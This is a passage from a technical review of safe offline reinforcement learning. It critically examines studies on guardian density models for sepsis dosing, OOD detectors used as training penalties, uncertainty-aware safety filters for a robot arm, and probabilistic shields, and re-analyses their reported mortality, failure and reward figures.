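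Researchers can filter out unsafe states, so the paper describes the condition on safe states as easy to satisfy, but filtering makes it harder to find a policy that stays inside the remaining data. For example, many patients with sepsis arrive with low oxygen. If researchers delete all windows with low oxygen, these patients start outside the data under any policy. If every dose in some state occasionally leads to low oxygen, no policy can be sure of staying inside the filtered data either.

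The results depend heavily on how the data were collected. The paper replaced the rewards for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards, and several learners still kept the robot upright for longer than the recorded policy did. Hopper's recordings stop when the robot falls, so the longest ones show the best behaviour, and a pessimistic learner treats the end of a recording as the worst possible outcome. HalfCheetah's recordings all have 1,000 steps, and training on the wrong rewards there mostly produced policies no better than imitation. The wrong rewards also generally led to worse results than the true reward on Hopper and Walker2d data from many different policies, because a learner can stay within such data in many ways, some of them bad.

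Hospital records resemble the unfavourable cases because they contain the habits of many clinicians and because stays can end early when patients recover. If researchers simply ended each record at discharge, a learner that avoided reaching the end of a record might keep patients ill. The paper warns that a bias in the data can conflict with the user's intention, and that even the right reward would then not produce the right behaviour.

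### Estimated deaths in the sepsis study

The sepsis study makes it possible to compare a guardian's effect on departures with its effect on harm, at least within a learned simulator. Yan and colleagues estimated the mortality of patients under each policy. This table adds the estimates to the concordance rates from the previous section, with standard deviations over five seeds:

| Policy | Concordance with clinicians | Estimated mortality |
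|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | – | 6.32% |
| GCQL | 0.909 | 5.53 ± 0.21% |
| GCCQL | 0.827 | 5.17 ± 0.14% |
| CCQL | 0.827 | 4.81 ± 0.34% |
| CQL | 0.789 | 4.86 ± 0.54% |
| GMB-TRPO | 0.571 | 2.32 ± 0.49% |
| GMB-CPO | 0.549 | 1.38 ± 0.48% |

Estimated mortality rose from 4.86% to 5.53% when Yan and colleagues added the guardian to CQL, and from 4.81% to 5.17% when they added it to CCQL, even though the guardian kept both methods' states closer to the records in the t-SNE plots. They nevertheless write that the guardian improved performance significantly whichever algorithm they combined it with.

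Both increases are uncertain. If the seeds were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.0 to 1.3 percentage points for CQL and −0.1 to 0.8 for CCQL. Comparing the two versions seed by seed might give more precise estimates, since they probably share their data splits, but that requires the results for each seed.

Estimated mortality falls almost steadily as the policies move away from the clinicians' doses. The table fits two explanations equally well. Better treatment than the clinicians' may exist, and the guardian may have pulled CQL and CCQL back towards the clinicians' results. Or the simulator may be too optimistic about unusual treatment, so that a policy looks better the more it differs from the records. In that case, the estimate for unguarded CQL is less trustworthy than the one for GCQL, and CQL's true mortality could be higher than GCQL's.

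GMB-CPO's estimated mortality of 1.38% is 78% below the clinicians' 6.32%, but we can't tell how much of this is due to the guardian because MB-CPO, the same method without it, has no mortality estimate. GMB-TRPO, which has a guardian but no explicit safety limits, has an estimated mortality of 2.32%. The difference between the two guarded methods may come from the safety limits, the optimiser, or the different ways they use the guardian in training.

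The appropriate intensification rate, which measures how often a policy increases treatment when a patient gets worse, can also be misleading. The guardian raised it from 13% to 30.5% for CQL, but estimated mortality also rose. Unguarded MB-CPO had the highest rate, 49.6%, even though its doses almost never matched the clinicians'. A policy that makes huge changes to the doses in every window will often increase them at the right time by chance.

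### Unsafe oxygen and urine output

Yan and colleagues also compared how often simulated patients fell below the limits for oxygen saturation and urine output. The four model-based policies allow a comparison with and without the guardian and with and without explicit limits:

| | No explicit limits | Explicit limits on oxygen and urine |
|---|---|---|
| **No guardian** | MB-TRPO: worse than clinicians on both | MB-CPO: fewer unsafe states |
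| **Guardian** | GMB-TRPO: fewer unsafe states | GMB-CPO: largest reduction for urine output, second largest for oxygen |

Explicit limits and the guardian therefore each reduced unsafe states on their own. If the simulator is accurate, keeping a policy close to the records protects patients somewhat, presumably because clinicians were already trying to keep oxygen and urine output up.

The result for MB-CPO is the best argument against counting only harm. The policy made implausibly large swings in fluid dose, yet it had fewer unsafe states than the clinicians, so a researcher who checked only that number would approve it. Nobody had set a limit on fluid, so the swings didn't count as unsafe. A list of limits covers only the harms that someone thought of, and it can't show that a simulator's predictions have become unrealistic. A count of departures would show that something was wrong with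 this policy, but not exactly what.

### Better detectors and better policies

If departures cause harm, a better detector should produce a better policy when researchers build it into training. Tumay and colleagues tested this with the five detectors described earlier. Their method trains a policy partly on steps from a learned simulator and lowers the reward of each simulated step by an amount proportional to

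$$\tanh\left(\max\left(\tau - \log p_\theta(s', a),\, 0\right)\right),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the detector's density for the next state and the action, and $\tau$ is the threshold. The penalty is zero for familiar pairs and levels off for very unfamiliar ones.

They conclude that better detection generally gives better policies. Of the five detectors, the neural ODE was the best on the heart-pump records and also led to the highest reward and the smoothest changes in pump level, but a policy trained with RealNVP was better at weaning patients off the pump. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the best detector also led to the best policy. But on Walker2d, with the stronger of the two base methods, RealNVP's policy scored 118.0 and three others scored 117.0, which is no evidence of a difference given standard deviations of up to 4.5 over three seeds.

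Hopper is the exception. RealNVP detected unfamiliar pairs best, but its policy scored only 95.5, about the same as without any density penalty. The diffusion model, the worst detector, produced a policy that scored 113.0. Tumay and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model's densities were so low that the penalty was near its maximum almost everywhere. Such a penalty hardly distinguishes between simulated steps, but it makes all of them less attractive than the recorded ones, which carry no penalty, and this can evidently help even when the detector is poor.

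These scores measure reward, not safety cost, so they reflect harm only partly. In Hopper, for example, the robot earns no further reward after a fall. The heart pump reward reflects harm more closely because it depends on how stable the patient is, but the patients are also simulated.

### Counting failures directly

An experiment with a simulated robot arm comes closer to a real test because it changes whether a system avoids OOD situations and then counts failures. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), the arm pulls the middle block out of a stack of three. A run fails if the top block doesn't come to rest on the bottom one. Before the robot takes each action, a safety filter uses a world model learned from 3,000 recorded runs to predict whether the action would make failure unavoidable. If so, the filter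 substitutes a safer action.

The filter can avoid failures like those in the recordings, or situations where its predictions are unreliable, or both. To measure unreliability, the researchers used disagreement among several models, and they set the threshold with held-out runs. The results come from 1,000 random starting positions in a simulator with hand-written physics, so the world model's errors don't affect the count:

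| What the filter avoids | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no filter) | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| OOD situations, with training on successful runs only | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Known failures and OOD situations | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| The same, with a cruder measure of disagreement | 54% | 18% | 28% |

Adding OOD situations to the known failures lowered the failure rate from 30% to 20%. With 1,000 starting positions, the standard error of that difference is about two points, so avoiding unfamiliar situations did prevent harm in this experiment. However, the share of unfinished runs rose by about seven percentage points, and the filter overrode 38% of the actions instead of 7%. The cruder measure, which mixes model uncertainty with ordinary randomness, had slightly fewer failures, but more than a quarter of its runs never finished. An unfinished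 run is harmless when the task is stacking blocks, but a treatment policy that avoids unfamiliar states by doing too little may well harm the patient.

The filter trained only on successful runs takes nearly the same approach as the safety result in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which is to keep only safe data and stay within them. It reduced failures to 28%, while the filter that also learned from recorded failures reduced them to 20%. Deleting harmful records removes bad examples but also information about what is dangerous.

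Seo and colleagues also report the world model's average prediction error over a run, as a rough sign of how unfamiliar the situations were. The error fell from 60.2 with the filter for known failures to 43.1 with the filter for both known failures and unfamiliar situations. But it doesn't track harm well among the filters that avoid both. Two versions that measure uncertainty differently had slightly lower errors, both 41.4, but higher failure rates of 24% and 25%.

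A simpler test with a simulated car shows how a learned model can hide both a departure and the harm that follows. The model's training data had no examples of the car entering a forbidden area. When the researchers had the model predict a drive into that area, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere. In a related test, a density detector using only predicted states identified 56% of the unsafe states, while one using both the state and the action identified 87%. The nearest-neighbour simulator for sepsis may hide departures in the same way.

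The filter does not guarantee safety. A fifth of the runs still failed, and Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the world model can be wrong even in familiar situations.

### Shields that know which states are unsafe

A shield restricts which actions a policy may take, using separate knowledge of harm. Yan and colleagues describe shields as tools for online learning that intervene just before an unsafe action. They contrast shields with their guardian, which works offline. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) compute a shield from a fixed dataset in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

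They assume that someone has listed the unsafe states and the target states, and that the researcher knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The data provide estimates of the probabilities. Around each estimate, the method puts a margin of

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_T)}{2N(s,a)}},$$

where $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the pair appears in the data and $\delta_T$ is the accepted chance of error for one transition. The method then works out, for the worst probabilities within these margins, the best achievable chance of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state. The shield allows an action only if this chance is above $1-\theta$.

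Suppose each of three treatments leads straight to either a target or an unsafe state, that $\theta$ is 20%, and that $\delta_T$ is 0.0001. Taking the observed shares as the estimates gives:

| Treatment | Times in the data | Unsafe results | Margin | Worst case | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 30% | 2 points | 32% | no |
| B | 1,000 | 5% | 7 points | 12% | yes |
| C | 10 | 0% | 70 points | 70% | no |

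A detector would accept A because clinicians often chose it, but the shield rejects it because of the harm it does. The shield also rejects C, because ten good results are too few to rule out a high risk. It therefore combines a limit on harm with caution about rare actions, and the size of the margin determines how much weight each gets.

Galesloot and colleagues add the shield to a method called SPIBB, which improves on an existing policy but keeps that policy's behaviour for any action with too few records. SPIBB assumes the existing policy is safe. The shield also removes unsafe actions from the existing policy and divides their probability equally among the allowed actions.

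In the experiments, there is at least a 90% probability that every action the shield allows is also safe by the same standard under the true probabilities. But this standard applies separately in each state and ignores the risks already taken. Suppose that in every state one action has a 10% risk of immediate harm, and that a patient who avoids this harm can still reach the target safely with a probability of 95%. The chance of avoiding harm is then 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%, which is above the required 80%, so the shield allows the action every time. A policy that takes this action in 20 successive windows would still cause harm with a probability of about 88%.

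The researchers tested shielded and unshielded methods on four small problems, with 1,000 datasets for each setting. The largest problem was a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states. The shield helped most when data were scarce, and the two versions performed similarly with large datasets. In the maze, the worst 1% of shielded runs had a better average than the unshielded runs as a whole. However, the results are rewards, not counts of unsafe states. Only unsafe states have negative rewards in these problems, so a policy with a negative average must sometimes enter them, but a policy with a positive average may enter them too. For example, a policy that reaches a goal worth 1 in 90% of runs and falls into a hole worth −1 in the rest averages 0.8.

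Using such a shield for sepsis would be difficult. The method needs a finite list of states and possible transitions. The simplified table of 716 states could provide that list, but 13 continuous measurements can't. The method also assumes that a sufficiently safe action is always available. If no treatment meets the threshold, it allows the one that comes closest and any others that are nearly as good. For patients who arrive with oxygen already below 92%, the researcher would first have to redefine what the shield should prevent, for example by counting only low oxygen that lasts several windows.
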